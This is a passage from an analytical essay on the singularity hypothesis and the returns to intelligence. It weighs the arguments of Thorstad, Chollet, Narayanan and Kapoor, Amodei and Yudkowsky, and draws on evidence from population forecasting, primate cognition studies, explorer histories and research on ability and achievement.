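Thorstad's main historical example is a forecast of world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to 24 estimates of the population at various times over the previous two thousand years. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), they reasoned that because humans can communicate and work together, a larger population might solve its problems better and so grow faster.

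In their formula, the population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until a fixed date. The population doubles each time the remaining years halve, and becomes infinite on the date. The date estimated from the data is late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says von Foerster chose Friday 13 November as a joke, because it was his birthday.

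The forecast looked like a modest extrapolation. Von Foerster and his colleagues noted that they were extending their data by only 4% in time. They also calculated that, with the same formula and the evidence of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimates seemed to be getting closer to the true date.

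The next table compares the formula's results with the actual population. The figures come from Thorstad for 1900 and 1975, Gibbs for 1960, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) for 2026.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| July 2026 | about 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

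For decades the formula predicted population growth better than the experts did. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes a retrospective essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. As late as 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The real population began to fall behind the formula's predictions only in about 1993.

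But the growth had stopped accelerating long before that. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports that Cohen dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s. The process that the formula described had therefore broken down within a few years of publication, but it took about thirty more years before this was visible in the population totals. AI researchers who look only at how capable their systems have become could miss a similar slowdown.

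Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says the model left out. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some form of regulation to keep the population within bounds. The example is still useful because the formula would have failed for anyone who took it literally.

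### Does the comparison carry over to AI?

Von Foerster's data also slightly support the other side, because they show that growth can accelerate for a very long time. But the population grew only ten to fifteen times over the two thousand years before 1960, from perhaps 200 or 300 million to 3 billion. The singularity hypothesis typically requires intelligence to rise by a factor of a hundred or a thousand in far less time.

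A better reply is that the cause of the slowdown might not apply to AI. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, accepts that technological growth slowed when population growth did, since fewer extra people meant fewer extra researchers. He suggests that AI could speed growth up again by making it possible to buy more researchers. A company that owned an AI researcher could run another copy as soon as it could afford the chips, without waiting twenty years for a child to grow up.

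This removes one reason for growth to slow, but others remain. Chips and electricity could run short, and people could decide to stop. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that humans or machines able to build a more intelligent successor might not want to. Population growth slowed for a similar reason, because of people's choices rather than a lack of food or space.

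### What a thought experiment can establish

Good imagined a chain of machines, each designing a better one, but nobody has observed such a chain reach superintelligence. Thought experiments like this can show that an idea is consistent. Good's example counters the claim that a designer can never, even in principle, make something more intelligent than itself. Chalmers stated the argument more formally, so sceptics have to say which step they reject.

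We can learn much less from a thought experiment about how fast something would happen, or how likely it is. We can imagine machines whose intelligence grows by 10% in each generation, or machines whose gains start at 10% and halve each time. Both scenarios are logically consistent, but the first ends in superintelligence and the second in a machine about a fifth more intelligent than its first designer.

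A chain letter has the same problem. If everyone who receives the letter sends copies to five new people, the fifteenth round will need more people than there are on Earth. If only one recipient in ten does, each letter leads to half a new letter on average, and the chain soon dies out. We can find out which will happen only by counting how many people send the letter on, not by reading the instructions more carefully.

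In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers describes a teacher's parody of Good's argument, which he heard after a talk at Berkeley. In the parody, a "superteacher" is trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Almost nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers says that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may impose diminishing returns.

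The parody doesn't refute Good's argument, because a teacher has to work with the brains that pupils already have, whereas an AI designer can change the system's size, speed and methods of learning. But this defence relies on facts about AI that Good's argument doesn't include. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if only Good's is convincing, its form can't be the reason.

A thought experiment, combined with what we know about the world, can sometimes support a rough judgement of likelihood. Chalmers, for example, shares the view that evolution is very unlikely to have come close to the best possible mind. But this view doesn't tell us how many years or generations it would take to build a much better one.

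### Sceptics extrapolate too

Thorstad uses a thought experiment of his own to explain why good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer because the remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper. The comparison shows how progress could slow, but not how many good ideas there are or how soon they will become hard to find.

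To fill the gap, Thorstad uses data on drugs, crops and computer chips, fields where each advance has required more and more research. These measurements make his case stronger than the pond alone would. But human researchers did nearly all of the work in those fields, so applying the pattern to AI researchers still extends it beyond the observed cases. He replies that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking. That is plausible, but a rapidly growing number of AI researchers might still more than make up for the increasing difficulty.

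The complaint that sixty years of debate have produced no evidence of self-improvement is also out of date. It was reasonable before 2026, when the research group METR published new measurements of how AI contributes to AI research. Whichever side they support, these measurements provide evidence about the rates that thought experiments do not settle.

Past forecasts of AI have erred in both directions, so they don't give either side much support. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. Other forecasters have expected too little. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top professional without a handicap, and it took less than two. In 2021 forecasters in a competition commissioned by the AI researcher Jacob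 Steinhardt expected the best AI system to score about 13% on a test of competition mathematics by mid-2022, but the best score was about 50%. Even Chalmers, who takes superintelligence very seriously, wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

Underestimates like these are a reason not to be very confident in a low starting probability, because people have often misjudged what would be extraordinary for AI. They don't show that rapid growth will last.

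### A weaker claim

Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial, but his arguments support the more modest claim that its defenders haven't given enough evidence for it. His wording moved toward this claim. Thorstad (2022), a working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported".

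Chalmers thinks opponents should say which obstacle would stop an intelligence explosion, and proponents should show that no obstacle will. In *The Singularity: A Reply* he argues that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it now. Someone could accept this and still agree with Thorstad that the hypothesis is improbable.

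*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends a position between the two. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do by enough to matter for safety. This claim doesn't require growth to accelerate through many orders of magnitude, so most of Thorstad's objections have less force against it.

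Retreating to this claim weakens the defenders' case. Thorstad points out that if AI improves more slowly, rivals have more time to catch up and people have more time to react. A less powerful AI would also need a more ordinary route to power, such as hacking, money or political influence, and defenders would have to explain how that route could lead to the enormous effects they expect.

Even so, growth can matter a great deal before it levels off. World population never became infinite, but it has nearly tripled since von Foerster's forecast. In the earlier example, the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 rises from 31 to 506 between the fifth year and the tenth, and anyone living through those years would have to deal with a sixteenfold increase even though growth would later level off.

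## The case that intelligence has an optimum or soon meets other limits

Thorstad doubts that AI can keep improving itself. Other sceptics accept that AI will become much more capable, but think there is less to gain above the human level than Good and Bostrom expected. Some think intelligence itself might have an optimum. Others think the world may be too random, too complex or too slow for extra intelligence to make much difference.

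### Chollet's ball

In a March 2026 post that Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, François Chollet objected to the idea that intelligence, like height, can always increase. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compared improving it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further work hardly changes it.

The ratio compares the skills a system acquires with the information it needs to acquire them. This definition of intelligence is narrower than the usual one in this debate because it leaves out how fast a system thinks, how much it remembers and how much it already knows.

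A guessing game shows how such a ratio can have an optimum. One player picks a whole number from one to a million, and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. Someone who tries one number at a time may need almost a million questions. Someone who always asks whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range needs at most 20, because 20 answers can distinguish 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possibilities. Nineteen answers can distinguish only half as many, so even a superintelligence could not guarantee success with fewer questions than a person who knows the halving method.

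Chollet thinks clever people are already close to the optimum for learning in general. He grants that machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but argues that people can get most of these benefits from external tools, such as computers and notebooks.

It is hard to check how close people are to the optimum. Towell takes the optimum to be Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full. People already score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to measure how well a system learns from a few examples, so the test leaves little room to show that a learner is far better than people.

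The optimum also depends on the problem. The halving trick is best only for a player who thinks every number is equally likely. Suppose instead that half the time people pick one of a thousand favourite numbers, such as round numbers and years of birth. A player who knows this can first ask whether the number is a favourite. If it is, 10 more questions are enough, and if it isn't, 20 more are. The average falls to about 16.

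Towell makes the same point with the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best on every possible problem. Evolution fitted human learning to the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of relationships in a small group. People may be close to the optimum on those problems but far from it on others. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the example of Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Computer programs play much better than Carlsen, and writing one is no longer particularly difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess, and that we feel like general thinkers because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

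The theorem helps each side less than it seems to. It covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to find, so we can't use it to judge how well people do on the problems that matter to them. It also rules out a machine that is best at everything, which is one reason Goldfeder and colleagues expect the largest gains to come from specialised systems.

Towell thinks Chollet's argument is weakest on external tools. A notebook can hold 500 measurements, but its owner can still consider only about seven at once, so they may miss a pattern that depends on all 500 together. For example, a lamp might light whenever an odd number of eight switches are up. If people flip the switches at random, someone who watches only seven of them will find no connection with the lamp. Towell's real-world example is protein folding, in which many parts of a molecule affect one another's positions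 at the same time. Scientists worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, before the AI system AlphaFold could predict the structures.

Chollet could reply that tools do help. Someone can work out whether the lamp will light by checking the switches one at a time and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. AlphaFold is also a tool that people built and use. But this reply treats the machine's abilities as human ones, and it gives no reason to think that a machine working alone would stay near the human level.

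Towell accepts that people may be close to the optimum at learning from few examples. But intelligence in the broader sense has many other dimensions, including speed and the number of things a mind can relate at once. So even if Chollet is right about his ratio, a machine could be far better than people at finding effective actions.

### Near the limit of prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they expect AI to far outperform people, as it does at chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. They think machines win at chess because they are faster, and that speed matters little in most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for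 the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many other tasks, trained people are already close to the irreducible error, the error that remains for any predictor, however intelligent. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, given everything a forecaster could know beforehand. One common way to score a forecast is to count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then square the difference between that number and the stated probability, so lower scores are better.

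| Stated chance of winning | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, gets an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A person who says 60% averages 0.22, so a superintelligence could reduce that person's score by less than 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In some tests of persuasion, participants had nothing to lose, and in others they were asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such tests are weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

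Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need to be more precise. Many people are poorly calibrated. For example, the events they call 70% likely don't happen 70% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't sure how much allowance to make for this. Calibration is a large part of forecasting skill, so if they excused every error that came from poor calibration, AI could beat the best human teams by a wide margin without refuting their predictions.

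The irreducible error also depends on the available data. In the election example, someone with access to every voter's private messages might be able to predict the winner with 95% confidence, which would lower the best average score from 0.21 to about 0.05. An intelligent agent may be good at finding such data. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the error to randomness in the events themselves, which no data could remove, but they don't measure how much of the error in political forecasts comes from such randomness.

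Small improvements in accuracy can be valuable too, if an agent can use them often enough. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it makes a reliable profit from an advantage of 2.7% on each bet. So even if people are close to the limit of accuracy, the returns to a little more accuracy could still be large.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Chollet, compare AI with people who have AI to help them. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people, and they care less about intelligence than about power, the ability to change one's environment. The comparison is sensible as long as the people contribute something. But Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in chess, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. If other work became like chess, people would add very little to what AI could do alone.

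### Reasoning makes no new facts

Even in a perfectly predictable world, an agent could also be limited by how little it knows. The investor Clifford Sosin makes this argument in "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That", an essay that Sébastien summarises in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*. According to Sosin, reasoning fills the gaps between facts that people already know. In law, coding and mathematics, the rules are consistent enough that an agent can solve problems by reasoning alone, so AI should advance quickly. In biology, materials science and economics, someone still has to build the prototype or wait for the clinical trial. Sosin expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but not to transform the world overnight.

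The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), makes a related argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn some things only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point be more intelligent than humans. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that intelligence can keep rising, but Pinker's point about observation concerns what the extra intelligence would achieve.

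In *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter says that our best laws of physics fit on a postcard and suggests that an agent who knew them would in principle need experiments only to save computation. Others reply that the laws describe how things change but not what exists to begin with, so even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to find out what a dog is before it could say anything useful about dogs.

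Sosin is therefore right that reasoning can't supply every fact, but that leaves open how much it could discover from the facts we already have. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. They still needed experiments to make the technique work, but much of the delay came from failing to see a use for something they already knew. The example comes from biology, where Sosin expects reasoning to help least.

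### Amodei's five limits

Amodei doesn't expect superior intelligence to transform the world in seconds or days, but he finds it equally implausible that social obstacles or a shortage of data would leave such an intelligence with very little to contribute.

To find a position between them, he treats the returns to intelligence as economists treat the returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei asks what would run out in the same way if intelligence were plentiful, and suggests five limiting factors:

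- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
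- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow change down, and an AI that shared human values would not want to break laws or harm people to get round them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Physical laws set fixed limits, but a more intelligent agent may eventually find ways around many of the other obstacles. For example, researchers could build a bigger accelerator, or learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. Amodei therefore expects these other obstacles to hold AI back most at the beginning.

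He still expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. By this he means millions of copies of an AI that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, sometimes with little funding, so he thinks that talent matters more than luck or money and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

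Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one. The first is at least as fast on average, but it leaves more time for experiments that have to follow one another. If a treatment needs five rounds of tests and each round takes a year, nobody can develop it in less than five years, but a thousand teams could develop a thousand treatments in that time.

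Delays like these could also make minds far beyond genius less useful than they sound. Suppose a research project spends nine-tenths of its time on thinking and one-tenth on waiting for experiments. Like Thorstad's partly accelerated algorithm, the project can speed up at most tenfold. AI that thought 100 times as fast as the researchers would already make it about 9.2 times faster, so even infinitely fast thinking would add little more.

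Amodei applies similar reasoning to self-improvement. He thinks AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that this will affect scientific progress less than people might imagine, because other factors will eventually limit what that AI can do. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes an interview in which he tells the journalist Ross Douthat that the ceiling in chess or Go is extremely high but that the real world has many other limits. He doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses.

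### Is the limit too close to the human level?

Critics think Amodei has no good reason to expect such a small difference between geniuses and something far more intelligent. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one commenter finds no argument that AI progress will stop at the level of the best humans. The commenter also asks how anyone could be confident that AI couldn't speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks, when it could put many times more intellectual work into a topic than our civilisation ever has. Another suggests that human-like robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster.

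The first complaint is partly wrong about Amodei's view. He expects AI to keep getting more intelligent but disputes how much difference this will make. A commenter in the 2026 discussion adds that a country of geniuses already counts as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definitions, which include very fast minds and very large groups of minds.

The complaint about bottlenecks is harder to answer. In the research project example, the time spent on experiments was fixed. If a more intelligent agent thought 100 times as fast and also chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, it would finish about 17 times as quickly, instead of 9.2 times. Amodei acknowledges that AI may get better at choosing experiments, but he doesn't estimate how many it could avoid, and his conclusion depends heavily on that number.

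In *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, one commenter expects diminishing returns to intelligence to set in only far above the human level, because human brains vary a great deal in ability even though they all weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts. This variation is good evidence that better minds than ours are possible, but weaker evidence about the returns to intelligence, since even the most gifted biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

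Some of the limits are also matters of choice. Amodei told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go to Mars, build automated factories and create a society of its own. He has in mind the maximum speed at which AI could improve human society humanely. Laws and customs would slow an AI much less if it ignored them.

Not everyone at Anthropic shares Amodei's expectations. An employee in the earlier discussion thinks technologies such as nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (structures that collect most of a star's energy) are likely in the long run if AI shares human values. The employee gives them a 30% to 40% chance of arriving within the five to ten years the essay covers.

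### What would count against each view

Each of these views makes a different prediction, so a result that refuted one of them could leave the others standing.

| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Machines will not need far less information than clever people to learn a new skill. | A system that knows no more than a person at the start learns many unfamiliar skills from a tenth as many examples. |
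| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. | AI beats teams of trained forecasters by a wide margin in one election after another, or regularly persuades people to do things that cost them a lot. |
| Sosin | AI will advance quickly in law, coding and mathematics, but only as fast as real-world testing allows in biology and materials science. | AI regularly designs drugs or materials that work at the first attempt, with hardly any new experiments. |
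| Amodei | Powerful AI will speed up biology about tenfold. | Biology advances by a century in a single year, or hardly speeds up in the ten years after powerful AI arrives. |

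## Did human success come from better brains or from accumulated culture?

The argument from human achievement assumes that better brains made humans powerful. A rival explanation is that human power came mostly from culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and habits that people learn from one another and add to over generations.

A simple model shows how a group's knowledge could grow without better brains. Suppose each member of a group of 100 people discovers one useful technique in a lifetime. If nobody learns from anyone else, each person dies knowing one technique. If they share everything and teach it all to their children, the group knows 10,000 techniques after 100 generations. If one of the 100 were twice as inventive as the others, the group would make 101 discoveries per generation instead of 100, an increase of only 1%.

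If humans became powerful through accumulated culture, we can't infer much from the gap between humans and chimpanzees about what one superintelligence could do by itself.

### Chollet's essay

Chollet argued in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and other people. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return to civilisation. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read.

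Chollet argues that most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people's work. He concludes that our circumstances, not our brains, limit what we can achieve. If brains were the limit, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world and would solve its major problems, but he thinks they do neither.

Chollet also pointed out that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Civilisation may eventually do it, through the work of countless people. He expected that no AI system would design a better one alone either, but that AI systems would join the tools civilisation uses to improve AI.

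### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in a reply for MIRI. Chollet had used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky responded with Laplace's rule for predicting coin tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule assumes nothing about which way a coin is biased, yet it learns any bias from experience. But it can't learn a pattern. If the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every toss correctly.

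A person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, and the theorem doesn't rule out something more general than a person. This reply succeeds because Chollet's argument needs a limit near the human level, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its situation, but argues that it may not need much. If an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. His best evidence is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Human players learn from a vast record of past games and from stronger opponents, and Yudkowsky thinks that even the most talented person who had to reinvent the game alone would lose to the weakest professional. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, yet it became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days.

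AlphaGo Zero shows that a single system can outdo the accumulated culture of a whole field. However, a Go program knows all the rules and can find out at once who has won, while nobody can test a million new drugs against a set of known rules. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence about fields where a system can practice quickly and easily, and much weaker evidence about other fields.

Yudkowsky compares children who grow up in the wild to children who grow up without light. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop well in the dark, but this doesn't mean that light contains the instructions for seeing. Evolution could rely on light because it was always there, and it could rely on other people for the same reason. He is right that we can't tell from children who grow up in the wild how much of our intelligence comes from culture, but his comparison doesn't show that the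 amount is small.

Yudkowsky is mostly right in the dispute about people with very high IQs. Einstein did not have a brain 100 times the normal size, and probably had no complex mental machinery that other people lack. Suppose an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, so natural selection could rarely favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore tend to be shared by the whole species, and differences between people are small variations on one design. Yudkowsky adds that no chimpanzee, however clever, builds rockets, and that this doesn't show humans can't.

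But the rocket example assumes that better brains explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is the point in dispute. People with brains much like ours lived for many thousands of years without building rockets either.

Chollet's observation that no human brain has designed a greater one does not prove that none can. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, objects that the same reasoning would show that nobody can solve any unsolved problem. Yudkowsky points out that Chollet seems to assume that no single agent can get much further on a problem than human civilisation has. Chess programs had already disproved this for chess, so Chollet needs a reason why designing AI is different.

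Yudkowsky also challenges Chollet's claim that brains have never been an important bottleneck in AI research. He imagines speeding up the researchers' brains a thousandfold, while letting them use ordinary computers but not run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might become 50 times as fast. He has no data to support this number, but almost any gain would count against Chollet's claim. The guess also partly supports Chollet, because it implies that 95% of the extra speed would be wasted.

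Florent Crivello, an entrepreneur, makes a related objection in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He quotes Chollet's suggestion that a scientist's own thinking may matter little more to a discovery than one transistor matters to a chip. Crivello asks why, then, special relativity was discovered by Einstein, a clerk in a Swiss patent office, rather than by one of the many physicists with university posts, more time and better colleagues. The example shows that good circumstances are not enough, though they may still be necessary, since Einstein worked on problems that earlier physicists had left unsolved.

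The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) takes a middle position. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence, and cites the prodigy William James Sidis as an example. But he thinks a simulated population of average humans would speed up science if it were larger and faster than ours.

### Children and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes at every kind of task. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from one another, children should do better mainly at social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping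 track of a reward after the experimenter had moved it. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying the solution to a problem.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its sound | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
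| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The overall results fit the second prediction well. Children were no better than chimpanzees at the physical tasks but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

The experiment compared young children with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, though, so it doesn't show that adult humans understand the physical world no better than chimpanzees do. Herrmann and colleagues chose young children so they could test them before school affected the results. They think that children later use their social skills to learn the rest of their culture's knowledge. But the children's brains also had years of growth ahead, and a test at a single age can't separate the effects of growth from those of teaching.

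Herrmann and colleagues mention another possible explanation. Children beat the apes at some physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause, such as what had made a sound. Humans may therefore be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

Later results raise doubt about the tests. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys do about as well as apes on the same set of tests, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reaches a similar conclusion about ravens. Either these species are unusually clever or the tests miss real differences in general intelligence, in which case the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weaker evidence than it seems.

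Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that culture mattered more than brains, because the ability to learn from others depends on the brain. The apes had some access to human culture, since all of them had grown up in close contact with human carers, but their brains couldn't absorb it. They copied a demonstrated solution at most a tenth of the time.

### The lost explorers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases in which people have roughly the same brains but different cultures. One, described in Kay's (2018) review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, is John Franklin's 1845 expedition to find a sea route north of Canada. The expedition carried fuel, enough food for years, equipment for making fresh water and a well-stocked library. Ice trapped it, and Franklin and his whole crew, more than a hundred men, died in a region where other people had lived for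 thousands of years.

According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, the men were mostly young and healthy and had about three years to learn how to survive. The Inuit knew how to hunt seals, find fresh water, build snow houses and heat them with seal-oil lamps. Henrich thinks nobody could work out so many complicated skills in one lifetime.

Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European expedition to cross Australia, in 1860 and 1861, and died on the way back. In a lecture also called *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) notes that they could not fish or hunt. They had depended on fish from local people and on nardoo, a plant the locals ate. A third member of the party, John King, survived because local people took him in.

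Explorers and locals had the same kind of brain, so a difference in knowledge is the obvious explanation for why the explorers died and the locals lived. But Henrich chose dramatic failures, and explorers who managed to feed themselves rarely become famous for it, so we can't tell from his examples how often ingenuity is enough. His examples also concern people of ordinary intelligence. Franklin's men failed to work out how to live in the Arctic in the three years they had. A much more intelligent agent might have needed less time, but we can't learn how much less from cases like this.

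Henrich's cases and the experiment with apes suggest that humans needed both suitable brains and accumulated knowledge. Because the effect of each depends on the other, it is hard to divide the credit between them. To estimate the returns to intelligence, we need to know how much more an agent could accomplish if its intelligence increased while its accumulated knowledge stayed the same.

### Does extra ability stop helping?

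Studies of ability and achievement come closest to answering this, because people in the same country share much of their culture but differ in ability. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, has followed more than 5,000 talented people in the United States. Most of them took the SAT, a university entrance test, at about 13. At that age, the test is hard enough to separate the very able from the exceptionally able, who would all get top marks on a normal school test.

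*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 participants from the top 1% of ability. More than 25 years after they were tested, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent or a very high income. Research that controlled for education level and university quality found a similar pattern.

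Lubinski and Benbow also describe 320 participants who were in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. About 44% earned doctorates, compared with under 2% of the population, and 15% held a patent, compared with 1%. These differences are large, but 85% of the group had no patent. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2015), as quoted by a former participant, reports on two larger groups. Four decades on, their members had a total of 681 patents and 7,572 academic articles, and 4.1% had permanent posts at major research universities.

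*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) used data on 48,558 people in Britain and the United States and found no point beyond which more cognitive ability stopped helping. For most outcomes, results either improved steadily with ability or hardly depended on it. A straight-line relationship with ability accounted for between 0.2% and about 26% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. Allowing for a curve, as there would be if the benefits levelled off, typically explained only another 0.1%.

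*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to contradict this. It compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income, although they earned twice as much (Linköping University, 2023).

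However, Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able high earners are, not how much ability helps people earn more. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 men are very able. A fifth of them get well-paid jobs, compared with a twentieth of the others, so 200 of the 650 men in these jobs are very able. One in ten of the 650 then gets an enormous salary by pure luck. The share of very able men is 31% both in the well-paid jobs and among those with enormous salaries, which looks like a plateau. Yet a very able man has a 2% chance of an enormous salary, four times the chance of anyone else.

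The plateau may also be specific to Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used similar data on 336,000 Finnish men and found that average ability rose faster towards the top of the pay scale. Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. He, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports the same steep rise in both countries.

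Within the human range, more ability usually helps, and it probably keeps helping near the top. But ability leaves most of the variation in success unexplained, which fits Chollet's view that circumstances matter a great deal.

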